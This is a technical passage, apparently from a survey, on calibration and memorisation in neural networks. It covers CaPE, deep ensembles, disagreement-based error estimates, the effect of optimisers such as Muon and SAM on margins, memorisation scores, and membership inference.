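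Liu and colleagues started from photographs of faces with known ages and gave each person a risk of an imaginary disease that depended on age. In the simplest version, the risk was the age divided by 100, so a 30-year-old had a risk of 0.3. They then drew one outcome per person, ill or healthy. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on 16,641 photographs and their outcomes, without giving it the ages or risks, and compared its predictions on 2,329 other photographs with the true risks.

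Early in training, the network's predictions were well calibrated. Later it memorised the training outcomes, and its predictions on new faces drifted towards 0 and 1. In a control condition, Liu and colleagues drew new outcomes from the same risks at every epoch, so the network had no fixed outcomes to memorise, and its predictions stayed well calibrated.

This control tests memorisation more directly than the comparison between reused and fresh images, because the photographs stay the same and only the labels change. It does not isolate memorisation completely, because after 50 epochs the network has been trained on 50 outcomes for each face instead of one, and this extra information also helps it estimate the risks.

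### Why calibration comes first

The order of events matches an older finding by Arpit and colleagues, recounted in *ChronoSelect* (2025), that networks first learn simple patterns that hold across many examples and only later fit the noisy labels that contradict them. Attri and Guth's training times are consistent with this. Their fitted curves imply that a network needs about 12 passes through the full CIFAR-10 training set to reach 95% training accuracy with true labels, and about 36 with random ones.

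The balance of pulls that explained the effect of clipping also suggests why calibration comes before memorisation. Suppose 30 of 100 people with similar faces fall ill. While the network treats the 100 faces alike, each person's outcome pulls on the same logit, and the pulls balance when the predicted risk is 0.3, which is correct. But the network can use any feature that distinguishes one face from the rest to move that person's prediction towards their own outcome. Once it has done this for all 100, the pulls no longer keep the predictions at 0.3.

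Liu and colleagues proved a version of both phases for logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, where the number of features $d$ and the number of examples $n$ grow in a fixed ratio. For an initial period, the mean squared distance between predicted and true probabilities falls with every step of gradient descent. If $d/n$ is above a threshold that depends on the length of the true weight vector, the training data are separable with a probability that approaches 1 as $d$ and $n$ grow. The weights then grow without limit, and training eventually pushes the predicted probability to 0 or 1 for almost every input.

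The theorem about the early phase is weaker than the result observed with the faces, because it guarantees only that the predictions improve at first, not that they ever become calibrated. In a simulation with 500 examples and 500 features, only one of which mattered, the predictions moved towards calibration before they collapsed to 0 and 1.

### A correction during training

Liu and colleagues designed a correction that uses the early phase, called calibrated probability estimation (CaPE). They first train a network until its loss on validation data is lowest. They then alternate between training it on the observed outcomes and training it on the share of positive outcomes among training examples with similar predictions. If the network predicts about 0.9 for a group of faces and 70% of those people fell ill, the second target is 0.7 for all of them.

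The method measures calibration on the training data, so it has to begin before the network has memorised every outcome. After that, the network predicts 0 for the healthy people and 1 for the ill ones, so the second target equals its existing predictions and corrects nothing. But Liu and colleagues got worse results when they used the second target from the start of training, because the network's first predictions are essentially random, and so are the groups based on them.

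The table gives the root mean squared difference between the predicted and true risk for five ways of relating risk to age. The CaPE column is for the version that weights examples by how close their predictions are.

| True risk | Stopped early | CaPE | Average of five networks | New outcomes each epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 0 to about 1 | 0.205 | 0.132 | 0.138 | 0.107 |
| Sigmoid: mostly near 0 or 1 | 0.248 | 0.227 | 0.242 | 0.231 |
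| Centred: around 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.066 | 0.045 |
| Skewed: near 0 | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.074 | 0.047 |
| Discrete: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.150 | 0.136 | 0.140 | 0.123 |

CaPE helped most in the linear case, where it also cut the ECE from 0.123 to 0.046. ECE here compares the frequency of illness with the predicted risk, rather than with the confidence in the predicted class. An ECE of 0.046 is close to the limit of what the test set can detect, because with about 2,300 photographs in 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance.

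The gains on real data were uneven. CaPE reduced the ECE from 0.109 to 0.051 in predicting from radar maps whether rainfall would increase. It also lowered the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, from 0.206 to 0.184. For the five-year survival of lung cancer patients, the Brier score fell only from 0.240 to 0.232, which is weak evidence of an improvement because the test set had 158 slides.

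### When averaging restores calibration

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. In the example with ten models, averaging removed all the overconfidence. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derived a formula that shows when this happens. For two classes, with an outcome $y$ of 0 or 1 and a predicted probability $p$, they define

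$$D(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\big]$$

This is zero for a calibrated model, positive for a model that is overconfident overall and negative for one that is underconfident. For an equal average of $K$ models, their result amounts to

$$D(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D(p_k) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_k(p_k)\big]$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_k(p_k)$ is the variance of the models' predictions for the same input. Averaging therefore always lowers $D$, by an amount that depends only on how much the models differ.

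For models that behave like samplers, this is exactly the right amount. Suppose each network independently has a 70% chance of giving a noisy cat a probability of 1 of being an animal, and otherwise gives it a probability of 0. Each network then has $D = 0.42$. Averaging two networks reduces $D$ to 0.21 on average, averaging five reduces it to 0.084, and averaging twenty reduces it to 0.021. As the number of networks grows, their mean prediction approaches the true probability of 0.7.

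Averaging the predictions of calibrated models makes the ensemble underconfident. Suppose two independent signs are each present half the time, and the probability of an event is 0.9 when both are present, 0.5 when only one is, and 0.1 when neither is. A model that uses only the first sign is calibrated if it predicts 0.7 when the sign is present and 0.3 when it is absent. The same goes for a model that uses only the second sign. When both signs are present, the average prediction is 0.7, but the event happens 90% of the time. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) gives the general result that an ensemble of calibrated models is underconfident and needs its own correction.

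Rahaman and Thiery averaged the predictions of 30 networks on each of three image datasets, and the average was always less confident than its members. Networks trained with mixup are often already underconfident, and averaging made their calibration worse. On CIFAR-100, averaging predictions made with random parts of the network switched off raised the ECE from 0.049 to 0.091. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) reports that averaging also worsened the ECE of networks that forecast El Niño, because the individual networks were already well calibrated. Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging first and then fitting a single temperature to the result on held-out data. With small training sets, this could halve the ECE of a standard ensemble.

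In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an average of five networks was closer to the true risk than a single network in four of the five cases. The exception was the skewed case, where all the true risks were low.

Averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share, because a shared error adds nothing to the variance. Language models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models make more similar errors, so agreement between good models is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems.

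### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

If memorising networks act like samplers, then how often they disagree should indicate how often they are wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds disagree on about as many test images as each gets wrong. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so it can be used to estimate test error on unlabelled data. Nakkiran and Bansal had earlier found the same for networks trained on separate datasets.

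Jiang and colleagues proved that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated for every class. Here the ensemble's probability for a class is the share of networks that predict it, not the average of their probabilities. With two classes, consider the inputs for which a share $q$ of the networks predict the first class. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an input with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the ensemble is calibrated, a share $q$ of these inputs belong to the first class, so a random network misclassifies one of them with probability $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$. For the noisy cats, both rates are 0.42. For random labels with ten classes, both are 0.9 if the networks choose independently.

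They also proved that the two rates differ by at most a calibration error that sums the mismatches over all classes. The table shows their results for 100 ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differs between networks | Test error | Disagreement | Calibration error, 100 networks | Calibration error, 2 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.044 | 0.424 |
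| Starting weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.098 | 0.450 |
| Order of the images only | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.101 | 0.459 |

Networks trained on the same images disagreed with each other less often than they made mistakes. A likely reason is that the images caused some of the same mistakes in each network, which comparing the networks cannot reveal. If so, an ensemble trained on one dataset would remain somewhat overconfident no matter how many networks it contained.

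In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal object, among other things, that the theorem requires such a strong form of calibration that the equality follows almost immediately. They also argue that the method is circular, because checking whether the ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels, and anyone with labels can measure the test error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but suggest that calibration can perhaps be assumed when the new data come from the same source as the training data.

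Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. Even on the ordinary test set, calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds images from ImageNet. The guarantee is therefore weakest when disagreement is high, which is when an error estimate would be most useful. However, the difference between test error and disagreement did not keep growing in the same way, so the estimate is more accurate than the theorem guarantees.

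Their last objection is that the disagreement rate reflects total uncertainty, both from noise in the outcome and from what the networks have not learned. The rate can be just as high on cat pictures with noisy labels as on an unfamiliar kind of picture, although more training data would help only with the second.

### How far this applies to natural labels

When networks are trained on true labels, most test images are easy and separately trained networks agree on them. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same type of network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. Accuracy averaged 94.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points between runs. If disagreement roughly equals test error, two of these networks would disagree on about 5% of test images, whereas two networks trained on random labels would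 disagree on about 90%.

On the hard images, though, the networks do resemble the ones that memorised random labels. They classified one test image correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. They got both right in 21.8% of runs, almost exactly the rate expected if the two results were independent. The runs that did best on half of the test set were hardly better than average on the other half, so retraining with a different seed mostly changes which hard images a network gets wrong rather than how accurate it is overall.

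A network that has seen too few cats and dogs can be unsure of the boundary between them, and its answers on these hard images then vary between training runs even if it has memorised no wrong labels. Disagreement between runs on natural images is therefore not in itself evidence of memorisation. Attri and Guth leave open whether their findings extend to memorisation that occurs naturally. Testing this would require comparing networks trained with and without particular natural examples.

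## Choice of optimiser and the size of training margins

Two networks that fit the same training labels can still have very different margins on them. Part of the difference comes from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues tracked calibration throughout training under five optimisers:

- Gradient descent computes the gradient on the whole training set at every step.
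- Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples instead.
- AdamW divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, and applies weight decay separately.
- Muon rescales the step for each layer's weight matrix so that all directions within the matrix contribute about equally.
- Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights.

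Muon dates from 2024 but is already common in large models. According to *On MUON optimization* (2026), the top-scoring language models with a publicly known optimiser all use AdamW, Muon or a variant of Muon, and Muon and its variants are overrepresented.

### How margins limit calibration error

Morosini and colleagues relate calibration to the true margin $m$ through the average

$$Q = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-m}\big]$$

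An example with a margin of 8 adds 0.0003 to the sum behind this average, one with a margin of 0 adds 1, and one with a margin of −4 adds 54.6. For $K$ classes and any distribution of examples, they proved that

$$\mathrm{ECE} \leq (K-1)\,Q$$

The proof compares each prediction's confidence with 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a right prediction, the difference is $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the true-class probability. For a wrong prediction, the difference is the confidence in the wrong class, which is at most $1-p_y$. Averaging within bins can cancel some of these differences but cannot increase them, so ECE is at most the average of $1-p_y$. Each of the $K-1$ wrong classes adds at most $e^{-m}$ to $1-p_y$, which gives the bound.

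If every training example has a positive margin, there is a lower bound as well:

$$\frac{Q}{K} \;\leq\; \text{train ECE} \;\leq\; (K-1)\,Q$$

When a classifier labels every training example correctly, its train ECE equals the average of $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability it gives the correct class, however the predictions are binned. For 100 fitted examples with a margin of 8 and ten classes, train ECE lies between 0.00003 and 0.003.

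A single mistake makes the upper bound almost useless. With 99 examples at a margin of 8 and one at −4, $Q$ is 0.546, and the one error contributes 99.9% of it. For two classes the bound is also 0.546, while the actual ECE is about 0.0095. For ten classes the bound is 4.9, which is uninformative because ECE cannot exceed 1. If the error's margin falls to −8, $Q$ rises to 29.8, but the two-class ECE rises only to 0.0097, since one wrong prediction in 100 can add at most 0.01.

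A large $Q$ does not imply poor calibration either. The model that outputs 0.5 for every dog and cat has a margin of zero everywhere, so $Q$ is 1 and ECE is 0. The margin controls calibration closely only on data the network has fitted completely.

### Sharpness and calibration during training

The sharpness of the loss is how strongly it curves upwards as the weights move away from their current values. At a sharp point, a small change to the weights in the steepest direction can raise the loss a good deal. Morosini and colleagues proved that their measure of sharpness is at most $2C^2(K-1)Q$, where $C$ limits how much a change in the weights can move the logits. Large margins therefore flatten the loss as well as lower train ECE, provided $C$ stays bounded.

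In their small fully connected network, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, sharpness rose and fell with train ECE, and the two peaked at about the same time. The table gives the correlation between ECE and sharpness during training, averaged over four learning rates.

| | Gradient descent | SGD | AdamW | Muon | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train ECE | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Test ECE | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.98 |

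Muon's test correlation varied so much between learning rates (standard deviation 0.28) that it was indistinguishable from zero. Its train ECE fell almost to zero while its test ECE stayed high.

The theorems explain why train ECE and sharpness fall together once the network has fitted its training set, but not why they rise together before then, since two quantities with the same upper bound need not move together. Two curves that each rise and fall once will also correlate strongly if their peaks happen to coincide.

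Interventions are a better test, and they suggest that sharpness itself is not the deciding factor. SAM kept sharpness lower than gradient descent and SGD did, but its train ECE peaked at a comparable level and fell more slowly. BulkSGD, which removes the steepest directions from every step, raised sharpness into the thousands, yet its train ECE peaked lower and fell faster. Muon's train ECE also peaked low and fell fast, although Muon did not stay in flat regions. Morosini and colleagues conclude that suppressing movement in steep directions improves calibration on the training data. Once a network has fitted its labels, however, a faster fall in train ECE only means that its margins are growing faster.

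Sharpness is also a poor guide to mistakes on unseen data. With two classes, an example's contribution to their sharpness measure is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. This expression does not depend on the correct label, so a confidently wrong prediction contributes as little as a confidently right one.

Muon's rescaling may explain its large margins, because it makes the size of a step independent of the size of the gradient. Under gradient descent, the steps shrink as the examples become well fitted, so the weights of a logistic regression grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Muon's steps stay the same size until the learning rate falls. AdamW's division has a similar effect, and AdamW is the other optimiser for which sharpness hardly tracked test ECE. The limiting direction also differs. *From Spectral to Frobenius*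 (2026) recounts that, on separable data, Muon in its exact form tends to the maximum margin for a given spectral norm (the most that a weight matrix can stretch any input).

In *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), models trained with Muon began to memorise corrupted data much earlier than those trained with AdamW or SGD, and ended up memorising more of it and less of the clean data. The paper proposes that Muon makes rote memorisation easier because its steps use every direction of the weight matrix.

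*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that sharpness on CIFAR-10 correlated with the generalisation gap within each optimiser, including Muon, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.69. Muon also trained stably at sharpness levels above the threshold that limits optimisers related to AdamW, so a given level of sharpness means something different under Muon than under other optimisers.

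### Why a large margin may not extend to nearby points

Morosini and colleagues attribute Muon's high test ECE to fragile margins, which are large at the training images but collapse close by. They define the robust margin as the smallest margin within a distance $\varepsilon$ of an example. If the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

$$m_\varepsilon \;\geq\; m - \varepsilon L$$

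With $L = 400$, a margin of 8 is guaranteed to stay positive only up to a distance of 0.02. Doubling all the logits raises the margin to 16 but also doubles $L$ to 800, so the guaranteed distance is still 0.02. Larger logits can thus raise a network's confidence in all its predictions, right or wrong, without moving the boundary further from the training images.

The next step in their argument is less secure. They suggest that large robust margins at the training images would carry over to test images because a test image typically lies within the same small distance of a training image. But their experiments use a distance of 8/255, which allows each pixel to change by about 3% of its range, and two different photographs of a dog usually differ by far more.

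Training a network on images altered to mislead it does not fully prevent fragile margins either. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) examines networks trained this way with Muon. In one setting, accuracy on ordinary images rose from 63.9% at the best checkpoint to 68.0% at the last, while accuracy on images altered within the strictest limit fell from 28.2% to 21.7%.

### Testing the explanation on a residual network

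Morosini and colleagues add two penalties to cross-entropy to target fragile margins. One grows when predictions change between an image and a version altered to raise the loss. The other is the squared slope of the margin with respect to the pixels. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps, or about 28 epochs, and took the test results from the step with the best validation performance.

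| Optimiser | Cross-entropy: accuracy | Cross-entropy: ECE | Margin objective: accuracy | Margin objective: ECE | Focal loss: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% | 0.081 | 80.1% | 0.056 | 0.029 |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 0.061 | 83.2% | 0.045 | 0.042 |
| Muon | 80.3% | 0.065 | 81.7% | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| SAM | 85.0% | 0.020 | 85.2% | 0.017 | 0.089 |

The margin objective lowered ECE with every optimiser, and by far the most with Muon. Only with Muon did the two penalties together lower ECE more than either one alone. Either penalty alone left Muon's ECE at about 0.05.

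This fits the fragile-margin account but does not establish it. Focal loss, which does not enforce margins at nearby points, reduced Muon's ECE to 0.025, and the three runs varied too much to distinguish this from the margin objective's 0.019. Focal loss did better than the margin objective with SGD and slightly better with AdamW. Restraining confidence alone could therefore explain much of the improvement.

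Muon also does not always cause unusual overconfidence. In the cross-entropy column, its ECE of 0.065 is close to AdamW's and below SGD's, and the differences are within the variation between runs. For all three optimisers, ECE is about a third of the test error, so these networks were still well short of the limit at which the two are equal. Muon's severe overconfidence appeared in the small fully connected network, which Morosini and colleagues trained past its best validation step.

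Training length also matters for accuracy. *When and Why Muon Wins* (2026) trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for longer. Muon led at first, but SGD with momentum caught up after the learning rate dropped, and both reached about 91.5%. On language models Muon kept its lead, and in the largest one its validation loss was 3.22, against 6.22 for SGD with momentum. A ranking of optimisers from 28 epochs on one small network may therefore not hold for longer training or other models.

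Under cross-entropy, SAM had the lowest test ECE of the four optimisers, even though it had the highest train ECE, at 0.006.

### SAM, flat minima and calibration

Larger experiments support the benefit of SAM. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, report that SAM lowered the ECE of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 0.034 under SGD to 0.015. For a vision transformer, it lowered the ECE from 0.097 under AdamW to 0.018 and raised accuracy from 71.4% to 75.4%.

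Their theoretical explanation is weaker. If $p$ is the true-class probability at the current weights and $\tilde p$ the lower one after SAM's exploratory move, they prove

$$-\log \tilde p \;\geq\; -\log p - \lambda H(p) + H(\tilde p), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\tilde p}{1-p}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a two-way split. They read the term $-\lambda H(p)$ as a hidden reward for uncertain predictions. But the right-hand side is never larger than $-\log p$, so the inequality follows from $\tilde p$ being lower than $p$ and adds nothing to it. With $p = 0.99$ and $\tilde p = 0.9$, the left side is 0.105 and the right side is −0.225, below any possible loss.

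Their measurements are better evidence that SAM makes predictions less extreme. As they increased the length of the exploratory move, entropy kept rising. On CIFAR-10, ECE fell and then rose, probably because the networks had become underconfident.

This does not show that SAM works by finding flat minima. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained an 18-layer ResNet with and without SAM, weight decay and data augmentation (random rotation and cropping), ten times each. They measured sharpness partly by the Fisher–Rao norm. Doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's does not change the network's outputs, so it should not change the norm either, and it doesn't.

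| Data and training | Accuracy | Test ECE | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 72.0% | 0.186 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, SAM | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 0.014 | 5.57 |
| CIFAR-100, plain | 53.0% | 0.220 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-100, weight decay | 52.1% | 0.099 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100, weight decay and SAM | 54.3% | 0.106 | 1.79 |

On both datasets, the plain networks had the flattest minima and the worst calibration. Differences in accuracy confound the comparison on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 weight decay more than halved the ECE and made the minimum sharper, with nearly the same accuracy. Adding SAM to weight decay did not further improve the ECE. Mason-Williams, Ekholm and Huszar had already found in a 2024 workshop paper, *Explicit Regularisation, Sharpness and Calibration*, that calibrated networks typically have sharper minima.

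The margin theorem suggests an explanation. Once a network assigns a probability near 1 to every training label, its training loss, gradients and measured sharpness almost vanish. Flatness at the end of training therefore partly reflects extreme confidence on the training data. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) proposes a flatness measure that estimates the generalisation gap reliably only for models that are not too confident, a limitation that would also fit this explanation.

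A sharp minimum does not show that a network has memorised its training data either. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate two rings of points. When they randomised some of the labels, the networks had to memorise, and the minima became much sharper. Moving the rings closer together also made the minima sharper, although the labels were clean and every network classified all the test points correctly.

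## Comparing predictions with and without an example in the training set

The direct test of whether a network has memorised a particular training example is to train many networks with the example and many without it, then compare their predictions for it. Neither high confidence nor a sharp minimum shows that a network has memorised the example.

### The memorisation score

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, turned this comparison into a score. For example $i$ in a training set $S$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, it is

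$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \text{ trained on } S}[h(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \text{ trained on } S \text{ without } i}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

The probabilities are taken over the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. A score near 1 means networks predict the label only if they trained on the example. A score near 0 means including the example makes no difference.

Computing the score directly would require retraining many times for each example, or about five million training runs for 50,000 examples and a standard error of 0.1. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so each network counted as "with" for the examples in its training set and "without" for the rest. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet. About 2,800 of the CIFAR-100 networks were trained on each image and 1,200 were not, which keeps the standard error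 below 0.02.

On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% scored at least 0.3. The high-scoring images were a mix of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled images, while the low-scoring ones were much more typical.

Many of the memorised images helped networks classify unseen images. Removing the 32% of ImageNet training images with high memorisation scores lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing as many images at random. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised images that strongly improved accuracy on a particular test image of the same class. Removing these training images lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images they had been matched with, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. Most of the matched pairs looked alike, and some were near-duplicates.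 Preventing memorisation can therefore cause a network to make new mistakes, and it may be overconfident in those predictions.

The average score over the training set is training accuracy minus accuracy on left-out examples, which is the error generalisation gap. The CIFAR-100 networks had a test accuracy of 72.3%, so if they fitted nearly all their training images, the average score was about 0.28. This supports the earlier rough estimate of the memorised share from test error. The individual scores also show which examples make up that share.

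The comparison requires retraining the whole network. When Feldman and Zhang froze the features of a network trained on every image and retrained only the last layer, just 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25. The frozen features already placed the memorised images close to others of their class, so most of the memorisation was in the earlier layers.

### Typical and atypical images

The score counts only predicted classes. Comparing true-class probabilities in the same way shows how training on an example changes the network's confidence in that example's label. Suppose the averages for two images are as follows.

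| | Probability with | Probability without | Loss with | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical image | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Atypical image | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1.61 |

A network trained on both images gives each a true-class probability of 0.99, so we cannot tell from its output that it has memorised only the atypical one. If a tenth of all images are like the atypical one and the rest are like the typical one, the average true-class probability is 0.99 on members and 0.893 on non-members. The atypical images account for about four fifths of the difference.

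The per-example gap and calibration error measure different things. If a two-class network has a confidence of 0.8 on every held-out example and is right on 80% of them, it is perfectly calibrated. Its true-class probability is 0.8 on the examples it gets right and 0.2 on the others. If training on these examples would raise each of these probabilities to 0.99, the per-example gap is 0.19 for the first group and 0.79 for the second, although the test ECE is zero. A logistic regression of the wrong form can also stay overconfident with unlimited data, when no single example affects it.

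### Guessing membership from the loss

Privacy researchers measure the same difference with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether an example was in a model's training set. In a medical study, just knowing that someone's record was in the training set could reveal that they have the disease. A common measure of the attacker's success is advantage, the share of members the attacker correctly flags as members minus the share of non-members it wrongly flags.

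Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, tied this advantage to overfitting. Their test takes a loss that cannot exceed some bound $B$ and guesses "non-member" with probability $\ell/B$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example. Its advantage is exactly

$$\frac{\text{average test loss} - \text{average training loss}}{B}$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the test classifies an example as a member of the training set whenever the network predicts its label correctly, and the test's advantage equals the error generalisation gap. For a network with no training errors and a test error of 0.22, the test classifies all members and 78% of non-members as members.

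Cross-entropy has no upper bound, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, and a threshold on cross-entropy can use differences in confidence as well as in accuracy. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet on half of CIFAR-10, and its error was 8 percentage points higher on test data than on training data. Using a loss threshold to predict membership was correct 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members, an advantage of 0.20. The network's probabilities therefore differed between members and non-members by more than its accuracy did.

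Members and non-members differed almost only at high loss. The 1% of images with the highest loss were all non-members, so a low true-class probability was strong evidence that the network had not trained on an image. Among the 1% with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, slightly fewer than chance, so a probability extremely close to 1 was no evidence that the network had trained on the image.

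### Adjusting for difficulty

A better test compares the network's output with other networks' outputs for the same example. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 networks on random halves of the data, so that each image was in the training set of half the networks. They converted each true-class probability $p$ to its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because log-odds roughly follow a Gaussian distribution. For each image, they fitted one Gaussian to the log-odds from the networks trained on it and another to the log-odds from the rest. The likelihood ratio is the density of the target network's log-odds under the first Gaussian divided by the density under the second.

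For the typical image above, the log-odds average about 4.6 with the image in the training set and 3.5 without it. For the atypical image, they average about 4.6 and −1.4. If every Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1, an observed probability of 0.99 is about 1.9 times as likely with the typical image in the training set as without it, and about 60 million times as likely for the atypical image.

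At a threshold that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of non-members, this test detected 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100. A plain loss threshold detected essentially none. The error gap predicted these detection rates poorly, since some CIFAR-10 networks with identical gaps had rates that differed by a factor of 100.

Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 randomly labelled images to the training set. The two Gaussians were much further apart for these images than for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, most of which showed hardly any separation. The average difference can therefore be modest even if, for a few examples, being in the training set completely changes the prediction.

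A simpler adjustment subtracts the average score of reference models trained on similar data. Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, call this difficulty calibration, although it does not involve matching confidence to accuracy. With minus the loss as the score, the adjusted score is 0.02 for the typical image and 1.60 for the atypical one. They measured the effect by AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Adjusting the loss raised the AUC from 0.676 to 0.731 on CIFAR-10 but lowered it slightly on CIFAR-100, from 0.911 to 0.903. According to *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024), errors in the adjustment can raise the scores of some non-members with high losses.

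All these tests use only the network's output, which may not reveal memorisation. *Stolen Memories* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2019) describes a face classifier whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair against a distinctive pink background. The network relied on his face in test pictures, but on the background in that training picture. Two networks could give the same probabilities while using different features, so a network that is equally confident on members and non-members may still have memorised some of its training data.

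### Calibration, label noise and limited data

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, asked how detectability depends on calibration. They describe the probabilities that different networks give to one example by two Dirichlet distributions, one for networks trained with the example and one for networks trained without it. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Three quantities determine the pair:

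- Label noise $u$ is the true probability that the example's label would have come out differently.
- The relative calibration error $\Delta$ is the proportion by which networks trained with the example overstate the true probability of its label, on average.
- Model uncertainty $v$ reflects how much the probabilities vary from one training set to another. It is larger when training sets are small.

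The average true-class probability is $1-u$ when the example is left out of the training set and $(1+\Delta)(1-u)$ when it is included. In each case, the variance is $\mu(1-\mu)\,v/(1+v)$, where $\mu$ is the average for that case.

In the main setting, $u = 0.5$, $\Delta = 0.2$ and $v = 0.25$, so the true-class probability averages 0.5 without the example and 0.6 with it. Both distributions have a standard deviation of about 0.22, so they overlap heavily and the best threshold has an advantage of only about 0.18. If $v$ falls to 0.01, the averages and $\Delta$ stay the same, but the standard deviations shrink to about 0.05 and the advantage rises to about 0.69. Two models can therefore have the same calibration error but differ greatly in how easily their training examples can be detected, because calibration depends on average probabilities while detection also depends on the spread around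 them.

Label noise has a similar effect. With $\Delta$ still at 0.2 and $u$ raised to 0.8, the averages are 0.20 and 0.24, only 0.04 apart. The gap is small partly because calibration error is measured in relative terms, and the same percentage of a smaller probability is a smaller difference.

Zhu and colleagues proved that the advantage is at most the square root of the sum of the two distributions' divergences from each other. For an attacker who sees only the true-class probability, this gives a limit of 0.46 in the main setting, well above the actual 0.18. But in simulations with ten classes, the advantage rose with $\Delta$ and fell with $u$ and $v$, as the limit predicts. It was largest when the attacker saw all ten probabilities, smaller with only the true-class probability, and smallest with only a list of the classes above a probability threshold.

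The simulations drew their probabilities from Dirichlet distributions, so they test the bounds but not the assumption that network outputs follow these distributions. To support that assumption, Zhu and colleagues fitted Dirichlet distributions to the outputs of a small network trained on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the fit was close. However, they pooled the outputs for different images of the same class, whereas the theory concerns the outputs of many networks for a single image.

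The model has two limitations for studying calibration on unseen data. First, it assumes that networks trained without the example give its label the correct probability on average, so it cannot represent overconfidence on non-members. In effect, $\Delta$ is a per-example gap, not a test ECE. Second, the model allows $v$ to rise while $\Delta$ stays fixed. In practice, smaller training sets usually increase overconfidence too, as they did in logistic regression and the vision transformer, so limited data can make members easier to detect overall.

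### What temperature scaling leaves unchanged

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number $T$, chosen on held-out data. With two classes, the true-class probability depends only on the true margin $m$, and scaling changes this probability from $\sigma(m)$ to $\sigma(m/T)$. For any positive $T$, a larger margin still gives a larger probability, so the ranking of examples by true-class probability stays the same.

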